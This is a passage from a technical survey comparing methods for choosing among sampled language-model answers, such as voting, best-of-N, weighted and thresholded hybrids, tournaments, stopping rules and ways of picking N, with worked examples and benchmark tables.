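*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, using eight models and five benchmarks. After correcting for the number of comparisons, it found no improvement over a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations. Confidence differs from a separately trained reward model's score, so the result does not carry over directly to MoB, but it makes it doubtful that adding scores to a vote will generally help. The study also found that eight samples raised accuracy by three times as many points for non-reasoning models as for reasoning models, but the reasoning models had only a third as much room for improvement. MoB's gains in points may also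 be smaller on benchmarks that newer models already mostly solve.

The published accuracy figures for MoB come from five benchmarks with short final answers, which a program can extract and match. Rakhsha and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to such tasks. Two essays or two programs are rarely identical, so every sample would count as a different answer. MoB would then return the same result as best-of-N, because the top-scored sample always has the largest weight of any single sample. Extending MoB to essays or programs would require a way to decide which outputs count as the same answer, for example by running programs on the same inputs and comparing the results.

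## How do other ways of combining votes and scores compare?

MoB weights each sample by its rank and returns the answer with the most weight. Several other rules also use both how often an answer appears and its scores, and they can select different answers from the same batch. In the following ten invented samples, each final answer is more common than the one above it but has a lower average score.

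| Final answer | Scores | Samples | Average score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.90, 0.80 | 2 | 0.85 | 1.70 |
| C | 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 | 3 | 0.60 | 1.80 |
| D | 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 | 4 | 0.225 | 0.90 |

Best-of-10 returns A, a plurality vote returns D, and adding up each answer's scores returns C. MoB with m = 3 returns B, which gets 38.6% of the weight. Nothing in the batch shows which of the four answers is correct.

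### Adding up the scores

Weighted best-of-N returns the answer with the largest sum of scores. Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) used it under the name "voting verifier" in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*. For each task, they trained a small model on solutions to 1,000 questions to estimate the probability that a solution leads to the correct answer. The table gives accuracies in percent on GSM8K with 100 samples per question.

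| Base model | Plurality vote | Best-of-100 | Weighted best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |

With code-davinci-002, choosing the top-scored solution was 14 points worse than voting, but weighting the votes by the same scores was 2 points better than voting alone. A verifier can therefore improve a vote even if it is bad at choosing a single solution. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, combining votes with the scores did not improve on using the scores alone. Voting alone was right on at most 46% of questions, while best-of-100 and weighted voting were both right on at least 92%.

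As N grows, each answer's sum divided by N approaches its frequency times its average score. The correct answer wins in the limit if it has the largest product. The rule depends on average scores, whereas best-of-N and MoB depend on the highest ones. A few wrong solutions with extreme scores do little harm if scores can't exceed 1. But a rare correct answer can easily lose. For example, a correct answer with a frequency of 5% and an average score of 0.9 has a product of 0.045, so it loses to a wrong answer with a frequency of 40% and an average score of 0.15, whose product is 0.06.

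The rule also depends on where the scale's zero is. Adding 1 to every score in the example changes the result from C to D, because each sample now adds an extra point to its answer's total. Subtracting the average score of 0.535 gives B, and subtracting 1 gives A. None of these shifts changes the answer that Best-of-N or MoB returns. The rule's dependence on the zero is a serious problem for reward models trained on human preferences, because their scores have no fixed zero.

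Li and colleagues avoided the problem by using probabilities as scores. Montgomery and colleagues trained their reward model with a penalty that keeps its scores centred around zero. *ROBON* (Geuter and Kornhardt, 2025) replaces each score with its percentile among stored scores for the same base model. It draws samples from four base models in turn and uses both rewards and agreement to decide which samples to keep. With a budget of 256 samples, it averaged 58.1% on five benchmarks, compared with about 56.3% for best-of-256 with any one of the models. Each figure has a standard error of more than one percentage point, so the gain is uncertain, and it disappeared when the method was run without the percentiles.

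### Letting only the top samples vote

Cobbe and colleagues also tried a plurality vote among only the highest-scored solutions. In the example, a vote among the top three or four samples returns B, and a vote among the top six, seven or eight returns C. Using only the top sample is the same as best-of-N, and using all ten is an ordinary plurality vote.

This rule is a version of rank weighting with a hard cutoff. Samples above the cutoff each get a full vote and the rest get none, whereas MoB's weights decline gradually with rank. If the number of voters grows with N, but more slowly than N, both rules return the same answer in the limit, which is the one with the largest product of frequency and tail weight.

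Cobbe and colleagues found that 3 to 5 voters worked best with 100 samples, and about 30 with 3,200. MoB with m = √N has about 19 effective votes with 100 samples and 113 with 3,200, roughly four times as many or more. The square-root rule may therefore rely too little on the highest scores for a verifier like theirs. But this evidence comes from one verifier on grade-school problems, and finding the best cutoff requires questions with known answers.

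### Best-of-Majority

*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses the votes to decide which answers are eligible and the scores to choose among them. The method discards every answer whose share of the samples is below a threshold α and ranks the others by reward. In the example, a threshold of 20% removes A, so the method returns B. A threshold of 30% gives C, and 40% gives D.

The threshold is there because answers the base model rarely produces are also rare in the reward model's training data, so their scores are less reliable. In the question about Jeff and Brad, the base model gives the correct answer half the time and a wrong answer a tenth of the time, but the reward model prefers the wrong one. Any threshold between 10% and 50% solves this problem once N is large.

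The theory allows the user to submit up to k different answers and counts a success if any of them is correct. Setting k = 1 gives the usual case. It assumes that each answer has one score between 0 and 1, and that exactly one answer is best. Let ε² be the average squared error of the scores over the base model's samples, and ε_opt the error on the correct answer. For questions with right and wrong answers, Di and colleagues prove that with α = 3p/4 the probability of failure is at most

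ε_opt + 2ε / √(pk) + (5/p) · e^(−Np/32).

The last term covers batches with unrepresentative frequencies. In all other batches, the correct answer passes the threshold and every answer with a probability below p/4 misses it. If the method still fails, k wrong answers must have scored at least as high as the correct one. Each of these is a large error on a fairly common answer, so together they greatly increase the average squared error, ε². If the correct answer has a score of 1, k such errors require ε² to be at least kp/4. In that case, with p = 0.3 and one submission, the method cannot fail in these batches if ε² is below 0.075.

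The bound on the number of samples is loose. At p = 0.3, it takes about 790 samples to reduce the last term to 1%. But Di and colleagues also prove that, apart from constant factors, no method can guarantee a smaller loss from errors in the scores. If 2k answers are equally common and have the same score, but only one is the best, k submissions will miss it half the time.

They argue that neither voting nor best-of-N has such a guarantee:

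- **Voting.** If k wrong answers are each more common than the correct one, a vote over a large batch submits exactly those k and fails, however accurate the reward model is.
- **Best-of-N.** Rare answers contribute little to the average error, so their scores can be badly wrong even if ε² is small. If 1% of samples are wrong but have a score of 1, they add only 0.01 to ε², yet most large batches contain at least one of them. For a fixed ε² and k, the worst-case loss of best-of-N grows with N until it reaches a constant.

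Di and colleagues extend the first argument to weighted votes, but their proof requires partly correct answers with a true reward of one half. If answers are either right or wrong and the scores are exact, wrong answers score zero, so weighted best-of-N succeeds whenever the batch contains the correct answer. The theorem therefore has little bearing on weighted best-of-N for ordinary mathematics problems.

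Best-of-Majority is called "scaling-monotonic", which here means that its loss becomes arbitrarily small when the reward model is accurate enough, for all large enough N. Accuracy could still fall at some points as N increases.

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Instruct as the base model and AceMath-7B-RM as the reward model, with 2,000 samples per question on GSM8K and 500 on the other two benchmarks. The table gives accuracies in percent for one and ten submissions.

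| Method | MATH-500, k = 1 | AIME 2024, k = 1 | GSM8K, k = 1 | MATH-500, k = 10 | AIME 2024, k = 10 | GSM8K, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N (α = 0) | 83.6 | 53.3 | 83.6 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 93.3 |
| α = 0.003 | 86.0 | 56.7 | 85.3 | 90.0 | 73.3 | 92.7 |
| α = 0.007 | 86.6 | 56.7 | 85.9 | 90.2 | 70.0 | 92.1 |
| α = 0.015 | 87.4 | 50.0 | 86.2 | 89.8 | 60.0 | 91.2 |
| Plurality vote | 86.4 | 36.7 | 82.7 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 93.0 |

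With 500 samples, a threshold of 0.003 removes only answers that occur once, and this alone added 2.4 points on MATH-500. The theoretical thresholds are much higher for most questions, but they depend on p, which the user doesn't know. With one submission, the number of AIME 2024 problems solved differs by at most two between thresholds, so those differences mean little.

For the best-of-N results in this table, Di and colleagues gave each answer the average score of its samples, so an answer with one lucky sample could beat an answer with hundreds of good ones. Ordinary best-of-N gives common answers more chances at the top score and might have done better, in which case the gain from the threshold would be smaller. The results also did not show the advantage that the theory predicts for Best-of-Majority with many submissions. With ten submissions, best-of-N did at least as well on AIME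 2024 and GSM8K for every threshold in the table.

### Penalising rare answers gradually

A hard threshold treats an answer just below it very differently from one just above. *Pessimistic verification*, which Montgomery and colleagues adopted from Shi and Jin (2025), instead gives each answer the value

average score − κ · ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of samples with that answer and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Montgomery and colleagues used κ = 0.5, which gives B in the example. The rule returns A if κ is below 0.26, C if it is between 1.30 and 3.26, and D if it is higher still.

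They compared both hybrid rules with voting and best-of-N, using 32 samples and the same two models as in their AIME 2025 result described earlier.

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted best-of-32 | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

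Best-of-32 was worse than voting on all three mathematics benchmarks, but both hybrids beat voting on all four benchmarks. Their gains were modest, at 0.5 to 2.5 points, but added almost no computing time. On one processor, generating 32 solutions took 1,434 seconds and scoring them took 1.7. A verifier that reasons in writing about each solution took 3,424 seconds to check every solution twice. The two hybrids differed by at most 0.6 points, so the exact formula seems to matter less than using votes and scores together.

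### Penalising unusual samples

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, limit how far the selection can move away from the base model's own probabilities. Their method is pessimistic in the sense that it distrusts high scores for outputs the base model seldom produces. It looks for high rewards but subtracts a penalty based on the χ²-divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A penalty of this type leads to maximising

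(average score) − (β/2) · (average of π(y) / π₁(y)),

where π(y) is the probability of selecting sample y, π₁(y) is its probability under the base model, and both averages are over selected samples. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best π(y) is π₁(y) multiplied by (score − cutoff)/β, or zero for scores below the cutoff. The cutoff is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1.

If the ten samples in the example stand in for the base model and the penalty strength β is 0.1, the cutoff is 0.59. The method then selects at random, returning B 52% of the time, A 36% and C 12%. β determines how selective the method is, so a larger batch doesn't make it more selective.

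Huang and colleagues prove that their pessimistic method has the best possible worst-case guarantee for a given average squared error and coverage, and that this guarantee does not get worse as N grows. On GSM8K with the OASST reward model, the accuracy of best-of-N rose and then fell as N grew, while that of the pessimistic method did not fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), the last of whom also co-wrote the Huang paper, consider the method too conservative in *From Curiosity to Caution*. They point out that it rarely beats best-of-N when N is well chosen, because it restrains all unusual outputs equally, including good ones.

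Their alternative, *caution*, subtracts a separate penalty from each sample's score. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of typical solutions, which the base model writes for training questions. The penalty is the network's error, which tends to be larger for solutions unlike those it was trained on. If the penalty were 0.3 for the sample with answer A and 0.1 for all the others, A's score would fall to 0.65 and the best sample with answer B would win with 0.80. Training the network requires questions but not their correct answers.

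Yu and colleagues tested the method with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OASST for N up to 512, training the network only on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N and the accuracy at N = 512, in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K, highest | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, highest | MATH-500, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, highest | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
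| Penalty only | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution prevented most of the decline and was 9.6 points more accurate than best-of-N at N = 512. The gain over best-of-N at its best N was 3.3 points. Accuracy with caution fell 1.5 points from its peak in the table, although Yu and colleagues describe it as rising throughout.

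The penalty alone did almost as well as the combination on GSM8K and better on the other two benchmarks, so in these experiments avoiding unusual solutions helped more than choosing high rewards. Part of the effect may come from formatting. In one example, the solution with the highest reward out of 1,000 was wrong and lacked the required final line. Caution moved it from first place to rank 996. A format check might therefore achieve some of the same gain.

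### Tournaments of pairwise comparisons

The tournaments of Chen and colleagues need neither a reward model nor matching answers. In a knockout tournament, a language model writes N solutions, and the method pairs them at random. A language model compares each pair K times, and the solution it prefers more often advances. The method returns the last solution left. This takes at most (K + 1)N calls to the model, including those that write the solutions.

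As noted earlier, the model must favour the correct solution in every pairing with a wrong one. If it does so with probability at least A, one round raises the share of correct solutions from p to at least

p + p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

which is the formula for best-of-2. Each round applies it again to the survivors. Starting from p = 0.3 with A = 0.75, the probability of a correct result is at least 65% with 8 solutions, 92% with 64 and 99% with 1,024.

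Best-of-N does not have this guarantee, even if its reward model's pairwise accuracy averages 0.75. With fixed scores, a wrong solution that outscores a correct one does so every time, and a tournament based on those scores would return the top-scored sample, which is A in the example.

Chen and colleagues also propose a league, which compares every solution with several opponents and returns the one with the highest win rate. A league can still return a correct solution despite systematic errors in some pairings, as long as some correct solution has a higher average win rate than every wrong one. In their experiments, leagues and knockouts were about equally accurate.

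On GPQA, a knockout tournament using a mixture of Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B raised accuracy from 45% with one solution to 55% with 64. With 8 solutions and about 40 model calls, it was more accurate than a plurality vote among 64. On GPQA Diamond, the reasoning model QwQ-32B improved from 60% to 72% with 16 solutions. But with Llama-3.1 alone, the tournament did not consistently beat voting. Chen and colleagues suggest that side-by-side comparison helps when a model can check one chain of reasoning against another, but helps less when the model lacks the necessary knowledge. They did not compare tournaments with best-of-N.

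A model can also compare all the solutions at once. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to read up to 16 solutions and pick the best one. Choosing among eight solutions, it beat a plurality vote in all nine combinations of three mathematics competitions and three base models. It led by at most 2 points on the two AIME sets and by 5 to 11 points on HMMT 2025. Without this training, the same model did worse than voting in eight of the nine combinations.

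### Learning how to combine the signals

All the rules above fix the balance between votes and scores in advance or through one adjustable number. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small ranking model to learn the balance from questions with known answers. Their method uses no reward model. The ranking model's five inputs include an answer's votes relative to the leading answer, its length, and how similar the lines of reasoning behind it are.

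With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on PopQA, a set of factual questions, the ranking model needed 18 samples to beat a vote among 99. With 99 samples each, its accuracy was 6.8% higher than voting's on PopQA, 8.0% higher on HotpotQA and 3.6% higher on MATH-500. These are relative gains, so the differences in percentage points are smaller.

Shyamal, Ekbote and colleagues (2026), in *SCATR*, trained a scorer on the base model's internal state at the end of each solution, typically using a few hundred questions. For mathematics problems, they add up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer, as in weighted best-of-N. They tested the scorer on datasets not used in training, which is a fairer test of how it would do on new questions. However, every base model needs its own scorer, and the user needs access to the model's internal state.

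### Which rule suits which case

No study has compared all these methods on the same samples, so the following recommendations rest partly on the theory.

| Base model and scorer | Suitable rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer usually the most common, scores poor or missing | Plurality vote | Fails if a wrong answer is more common |
| Scores are probabilities and informative on average | Weighted best-of-N | Common wrong answers with middling scores |
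| Ranking informative, scale arbitrary | MoB or a vote among the top samples | Correct answers with only one or two samples |
| Misleading top scores mostly on rare answers | Best-of-Majority or pessimistic verification | Can discard a rare correct answer |
| Correct answers rare, scorer very accurate at the top | Best-of-N | One convincing mistake is enough to fail |
| No reward model, but reliable comparisons | Tournament or side-by-side selection | Extra calls to a language model |

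If the answers can be grouped and the scores contain any information, a hybrid is usually a better default than best-of-N or voting alone. Which hybrid is used matters less, as long as the scale of the scores suits the rule. The clearest exception is a difficult question whose correct answer appears once or twice in a large batch. Any rule that requires support from several samples will tend to reject that answer, and only an accurate verifier can pick it out.

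### When answers cannot be grouped

With programs and essays, nearly every sample counts as a different answer. A plurality vote is then an N-way tie, and weighted best-of-N and MoB both become ordinary best-of-N. Best-of-Majority returns nothing if its threshold is above 1/N. The remaining options are best-of-N, caution, and methods that compare solutions directly.

For code, then, the quality of the scorer is decisive. Shyamal and colleagues found that scores based on the base model's confidence in its own words selected programs barely better than chance did. Their trained scorer, used in plain best-of-16, was more accurate than a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model in seven of eight comparisons. With GPT-OSS-20B on HumanEval, for example, the trained scorer reached 93.2% and the reward model 89.8%.

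Toshniwal and colleagues measured side-by-side selection on the programming problems in LiveCodeBench. With eight programs from the small model Qwen3-1.7B, a random choice was correct 33.5% of the time and coverage was 45.6%. Prompting Qwen3-8B to choose among them raised accuracy to 41.2%, which closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random choice and coverage. When Qwen3-8B chose among its own programs, accuracy rose only from 55.8% to 58.3%, with coverage at 67.0%. Mistakes are evidently harder for a model to spot when they come from a model of the same strength.

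A vote can still group programs by their outputs on the same inputs, but essays have no such outputs to compare. Geuter and Kornhardt suggest measuring the similarity of open-ended answers with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. But two very similar essays can differ in a claim that makes one of them wrong, so a vote based on similarity might favor a common topic or style instead of a correct conclusion.

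## How can one choose N and judge the result when the answer is unknown?

Someone who uses best-of-N on a new question sees the answers and their scores but doesn't know which answers are correct. An answer can have a high score or a large share of the votes and still be wrong.

Repeating best-of-N doesn't show whether the answer it selects most often is correct. In an earlier example, it selected one wrong answer 45% of the time and the correct answer 30% of the time. After 200 runs, the probability that the wrong answer has been selected more often than the correct one is above 99%. A user can therefore be nearly certain which answer is selected most often, and that answer can still be wrong. The answers and scores would look the same if the 45% answer were correct, so a method without labels has to assume something about how scores or votes relate to correctness. The alternative is to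 label a *pilot*, a small set of similar questions, and assume that new questions resemble it.

### Stopping when the scores suggest a decline

Yano and colleagues propose a stopping rule that needs no labels but assumes that correct samples score higher on average. As samples arrive, the method fits a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores, treating the component with the higher mean as the correct samples and the other as the wrong ones. If the lower-mean component has the larger standard deviation, the method puts the fitted means and standard deviations into the turnover formula from the section on unlimited N to get a number of samples, n̂*. It stops once it has drawn n̂* samples, and otherwise continues to the planned N. In either case it returns the top-scored sample so far. It never stops before 32 samples, because the approximation behind the formula is unreliable for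 small batches.

Suppose that after 200 samples the fitted means are 1.3 apart and the standard deviations 0.4 apart. Then n̂* is about 197 and the method stops. If the standard deviations were 0.35 apart, n̂* would be about 990 and sampling would continue.

Yano and colleagues tested the rule on the pools of 10,000 samples from their earlier experiment. The next table gives accuracies in percent for a planned N of 8,192.

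| Reward model | All cases, no stopping | All cases, with rule | Reward hacking, no stopping | Reward hacking, with rule | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3 | 37.3 | 3.7 | 7.9 | 28% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.5 | 37.6 | 17.9 | 20.0 | 21% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5 | 39.4 | 4.9 | 8.6 | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 5.7 | 11.6 | 32% |

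The rule prevents only part of the damage from reward hacking. For the smallest Skywork model, always stopping at 32 samples would have given 15.8% accuracy on the reward hacking cases, about twice what the rule achieved. With a more realistic planned N of 512, the rule saved 15% to 25% of the samples and lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 0.3 points. Accuracies at neighbouring values of N suggest that cutting the samples for every question by the same percentage would have done about equally well. The rule clearly beat this uniform cut only for RM-RB2 at very large N.

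The assumption about the means was wrong in 11% of cases, and the rule then swaps the labels of the two components. If the wrong samples also vary more, accuracy falls from the start, but the rule never stops because the high component has the larger spread. If the correct samples vary more, accuracy would eventually recover, but the rule may stop before it does. Only 1.4% of cases were of this second kind, in which stopping can do harm. Yano and colleagues suggest stopping only if the means are at least 1 apart, which would reduce these harmful cases to 0.4% but also reduce the cases in which stopping can help from 71% to 57%. However, a difference of 1 is larger for some reward models than for others. On GSM8K, the average lead of correct samples was 1.3 for RM-RB2 and 5.3 for a Skywork model based on Llama.

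These percentages come from the true labels, so they don't show how well the fitted mixture separates correct solutions from incorrect ones. Its two components might correspond to two methods of solution, or to tidy and untidy formatting. The earlier experiments also suggest that the low component may have a large spread because of very bad solutions, which score too low to be selected.

### Stopping when the vote has settled

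For plurality voting, Komiyama and colleagues stop sampling once the leading answer is very likely to be the base model's most common one. The number of samples therefore varies by question, and the result approximates a vote among unlimited samples, which they call *best-of-∞*.

The method describes its uncertainty about the answer probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of probabilities that add up to 1. Its parameters are the number of votes for each answer so far, plus 0.3 for all answers that have not appeared yet. From this the method calculates the probability P that the current leader is the true mode. With s different answers so far, it stops when

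s · P / (1 − P)

reaches a chosen threshold. This quantity approximates the Bayes factor, which measures how strongly the data favour one hypothesis over its opposite. Three samples that all agree give about 37, while a split of three to two gives about 4. With a threshold of 30, the method would stop in the first case and continue in the second. (In their experiments, Komiyama and colleagues added one to each count to make it stop sooner.)

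With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, the method was as accurate with an average of three samples per problem as with ten samples for every problem, and as accurate with an average of about ten as with 100 for every problem. It reduced generated text by a smaller proportion than it reduced samples, because it tends to stop early on easy problems, which have shorter solutions.

Komiyama and colleagues prove that the method returns the mode with probability 1 in the limit of a high threshold and an unlimited budget, provided that no two answers tie for first place. But the mode can be wrong. The same model's unlimited vote reaches 90% on AIME 2025, so on three of the 30 problems a stricter threshold only makes the method more likely to return a wrong answer. Mixing in samples from a second model, Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, raised the limit to 93.3%, which is one more problem. Finding good proportions requires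 labelled problems, and the proportions don't always carry over to other problems. With proportions fitted to AIME 2024, mixtures of three models matched or beat their best member on AIME 2025 in 106 of 165 cases.

The same stopping rule could use a reward model. If each vote is the winner of a separate best-of-m run, the method stops when the mode of π_m is clear. Each vote then requires m samples.

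### Finding the best N with labelled samples

Labels for a set of scored samples make it possible to calculate where accuracy peaks. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called HedgeTune. It first replaces each score with its percentile u among the base model's samples, on a scale from 0 to 1. The winner of best-of-N has percentile u with density N·u^(N−1). If r(u) is the share of correct samples at that percentile, the success probability is

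P_N = ∫₀¹ r(u) · N · u^(N−1) du.

HedgeTune looks for the N at which this curve is flat, which means solving

∫₀¹ r(u) · (1 + N ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0,

and rounds the result to a whole number.

Suppose the share of correct samples at reward quantile u is r(u) = u² − u²⁰. This share rises to about 70% at the 88th percentile and falls to zero at the very top. The success probability of best-of-N is N/(N + 2) − N/(N + 20), which peaks at N = √40, or about 6.3. Best-of-6 succeeds 52% of the time, compared with 29% for one sample and 15% for best-of-100.

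Khalaf and colleagues also give a theorem on when such a point exists. It states that, for best-of-N and similar methods, the average true reward either always moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. This leaves four possible patterns, the same four that Yano and colleagues describe. However, the theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. For example, suppose that samples are correct below the 60th percentile and between the 90th and 99th, and wrong everywhere else. The success probability is then 0.6^N + 0.99^N − 0.9^N. It falls from 69% at N = 1 to 43% at N = 4, rises to 71% at N = 25 and then falls toward zero, so it changes direction twice. For best-of-N, the conclusion does hold if r(u) changes direction at most once. If that isn't known, calculating P_N for every N of interest and choosing the N with the highest value is safer than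 relying on the first flat point.

HedgeTune can also adjust a softer method that draws N samples and selects one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ · score). At λ = 0, all samples are equally likely to be selected, and as λ grows, the method approaches best-of-N. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues constructed a reward that matched true quality except among the top-scored responses, where higher scores meant worse quality. Even when this mismatch affected only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50.

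When nobody can label the samples, one proposal is to use a stronger but more expensive judge as a substitute for the true reward. The resulting N is only as good as the judge. If the judge and the reward model overrate the same wrong answers, the calculated curve may keep rising with N after real accuracy has started to fall. The chosen N is also a compromise across the pilot questions, some of which would do better with fewer samples and others with more.

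### Planning a whole budget from a pilot

Given a budget, Iyengar's planner, SPLIT, chooses which models to sample from, how many samples to draw and how much of the budget to use for checking them. The pilot typically has 8 to 64 labelled samples for each question, together with the verifier's verdicts. From these, the planner estimates how difficulty varies between questions, how often different models fail on the same questions, and how often the verifier accepts right and wrong answers. It then uses the success formulas given earlier to predict the result of each available option and picks the best.

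Iyengar fitted the planner on half of each benchmark's questions and tested its choices on the other half. The next table shows how many percentage points each approach fell short of the best choice in hindsight.

| Benchmark and decision | Planner | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, simulated verifier: models and samples | 0.54 | Always the strongest model: 12.35 |
| CodeContests, public tests: models and samples | 0.62 | Always the strongest model: 0.94 |
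| MATH-500: judge calls per answer | 0.06 | One call: 0.10; nine calls: 1.69 |
| GPQA: judge calls per answer | 0.02 | One call: 2.58; nine calls: 3.84 |
| SWE-bench Verified: acceptance threshold | 0.33 | Always 0.5: 2.62; no verifier: 3.58 |

On MATH, the fixed rule that uses the strongest model submits nothing when the budget is too small for even one sample. On SWE-bench Verified, a fixed threshold of 0.5 lowers the success rate of a single attempt from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejects some correct patches and there is no second attempt. The planner instead uses no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

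The planner's result also depends on what it assumes about the verifier's accuracy. The 0.33 in the last row comes from a version that lets accuracy vary between issues. A version that assumed the same accuracy for every issue fell 2.36 points short, hardly better than the fixed threshold.

The planner only has to rank the options correctly to choose well. If it overestimates all of them by the same amount, its choice doesn't change. On MATH, its largest error in predicting success averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points.

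A simpler method sometimes forecasts the actual success rate at a larger N more accurately than the planner's formulas. Iyengar compared those formulas with a power law fitted to the pilot's accuracy curve.

| What is forecast | Average error, planner's formulas | Average error, power law |
|---|---|---|
| MATH and CodeContests, simulated verifier | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| CodeContests, public tests | 2.1 | 2.8 |
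| SWE-bench Verified, verifier with a threshold | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified, best-of-N | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| MATH and CodeContests, coverage | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The power law predicts poorly when a verifier limits success, because it keeps rising past the precision ceiling. But for best-of-N, it had half the error of the planner's formula, at least up to 16 attempts, the most Iyengar could test on that benchmark. The formula depends on the highest scores, and a small pilot contains few of them. Iyengar also found that on SWE-bench Verified, selecting the top-scored patch beat every acceptance threshold from two attempts on, so even a nearly perfect choice of threshold did worse than plain best-of-N.

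All of this requires a pilot that resembles later use. When Iyengar forecast the coverage of 175 coding systems from a small pilot of the oldest ones, every method's forecast was far too low because the later systems were much stronger.

### Why asking more judges can lower precision

Asking a language model several times whether an answer is correct and taking the majority verdict can lower the precision ceiling, as noted earlier. If each answer has its own probability of convincing the judge on a single call, a majority over many calls accepts almost every answer whose probability is above one half and rejects almost every answer whose probability is below it.

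In an example from Iyengar, 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a judge, and the rest each have a 5% chance. A single call therefore accepts 47% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%. Suppose also that the judge always accepts 90% of correct answers and always rejects the other 10%, so extra calls don't affect them. If 40% of samples are correct, replacing the single call with the majority vote lowers precision from 56% to 50%.

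Extra judge calls can also raise precision while letting more wrong answers through. If each call instead accepts any correct answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many calls accepts all the correct answers, and precision rises from 46% to 53%.

Calling the real judges described earlier nine times instead of once raised the success rate on GPQA by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, the change was between −0.3 and +0.1 points. Predicting the gain requires data on individual questions, because judges' accuracy varies with question difficulty. When Iyengar used the judges' average accuracy over all GPQA questions, the predicted gain with 64 samples was 10 points, about twice the actual gain.

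### How many answers a reliable accuracy curve takes

Anyone who chooses N from a measured accuracy curve tends to pick a point that looks good partly by luck. An ordinary 95% interval around that point doesn't account for the user having chosen it after looking at all the others. A 95% *simultaneous band* does, because it has a 95% probability of containing the true accuracy at every N at once.

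In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculate how many generated answers such a band requires. For 100 MMLU-Pro questions, 6,400 answers are enough to draw a curve that is right on average for every N up to 64. Guaranteeing that the curve is accurate to within 3.1 points takes 192,000 answers with a standard design based on the binomial distribution.

Much of that sampling is unnecessary. At N = 64, about three quarters of the variance in whether the selected answer is correct comes from differences between questions, which add no error to the average when the benchmark is a fixed list and every question gets the same number of runs. Sarkar and Baichoo therefore run the selection twice on every question and count how often exactly one of the two selected answers is correct. This happens with probability 2P(1 − P) on a question with success probability P, so the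 count measures only the randomness within questions. Their method certified the same kind of curve with 79,133 answers.

Even with this guarantee, if a user picks the N whose band has the highest lower end, the true accuracy at that N may be up to 6.25 points below the best. Sarkar and Baichoo found that the median curve in 185 sets of stored scores came within 3.1 points of its best value by N = 10, so a band this wide often can't show whether 64 samples are better than 10. Getting a narrower band takes much more work.

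Bootstrapping a band takes fewer resources but has no such guarantee. In Sarkar and Baichoo's tests, 95% bands from a bootstrap within questions missed the true curve in 58 of 925 runs (6.3%), while bands from their own method missed it in none of 3,255. The bootstrap's miss rate is only slightly above the intended 5%, so it may be good enough for everyday choices of N.

### Confidence in a single selected answer

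An accuracy curve shows an average over questions, but a user with one question wants to know how likely the selected answer is to be correct. This requires *calibrated* confidence, meaning that 90% of answers given 90% confidence are correct. The winning sample's score usually overestimates the chance that it is correct, even if the scores are calibrated for single samples.

Suppose that half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and that 0.9 is the highest score. On easy questions, half the samples score 0.9, and 98% of those are correct. On hard questions, only 5% of samples score 0.9, and 10% of those are correct. For a single sample, a score of 0.9 is calibrated, because samples with that score are correct 90% of the time. But with N = 64, nearly every hard question produces at least one sample that scores 0.9, so selected answers with that score are correct only 55% of the time.

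The confidence therefore has to be calibrated for selected answers. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* trains a small network on labelled problems to do this. The network takes as input the base model's internal states for all N answers together, so it can account for how far the answers agree when it estimates the probability that each is correct. The method returns the answer with the highest estimate and uses that estimate as the confidence. These confidences were well calibrated for best-of-64 on AIME problems. The method also raised best-of-64 accuracy on mathematics benchmarks by up to 6% in relative terms.

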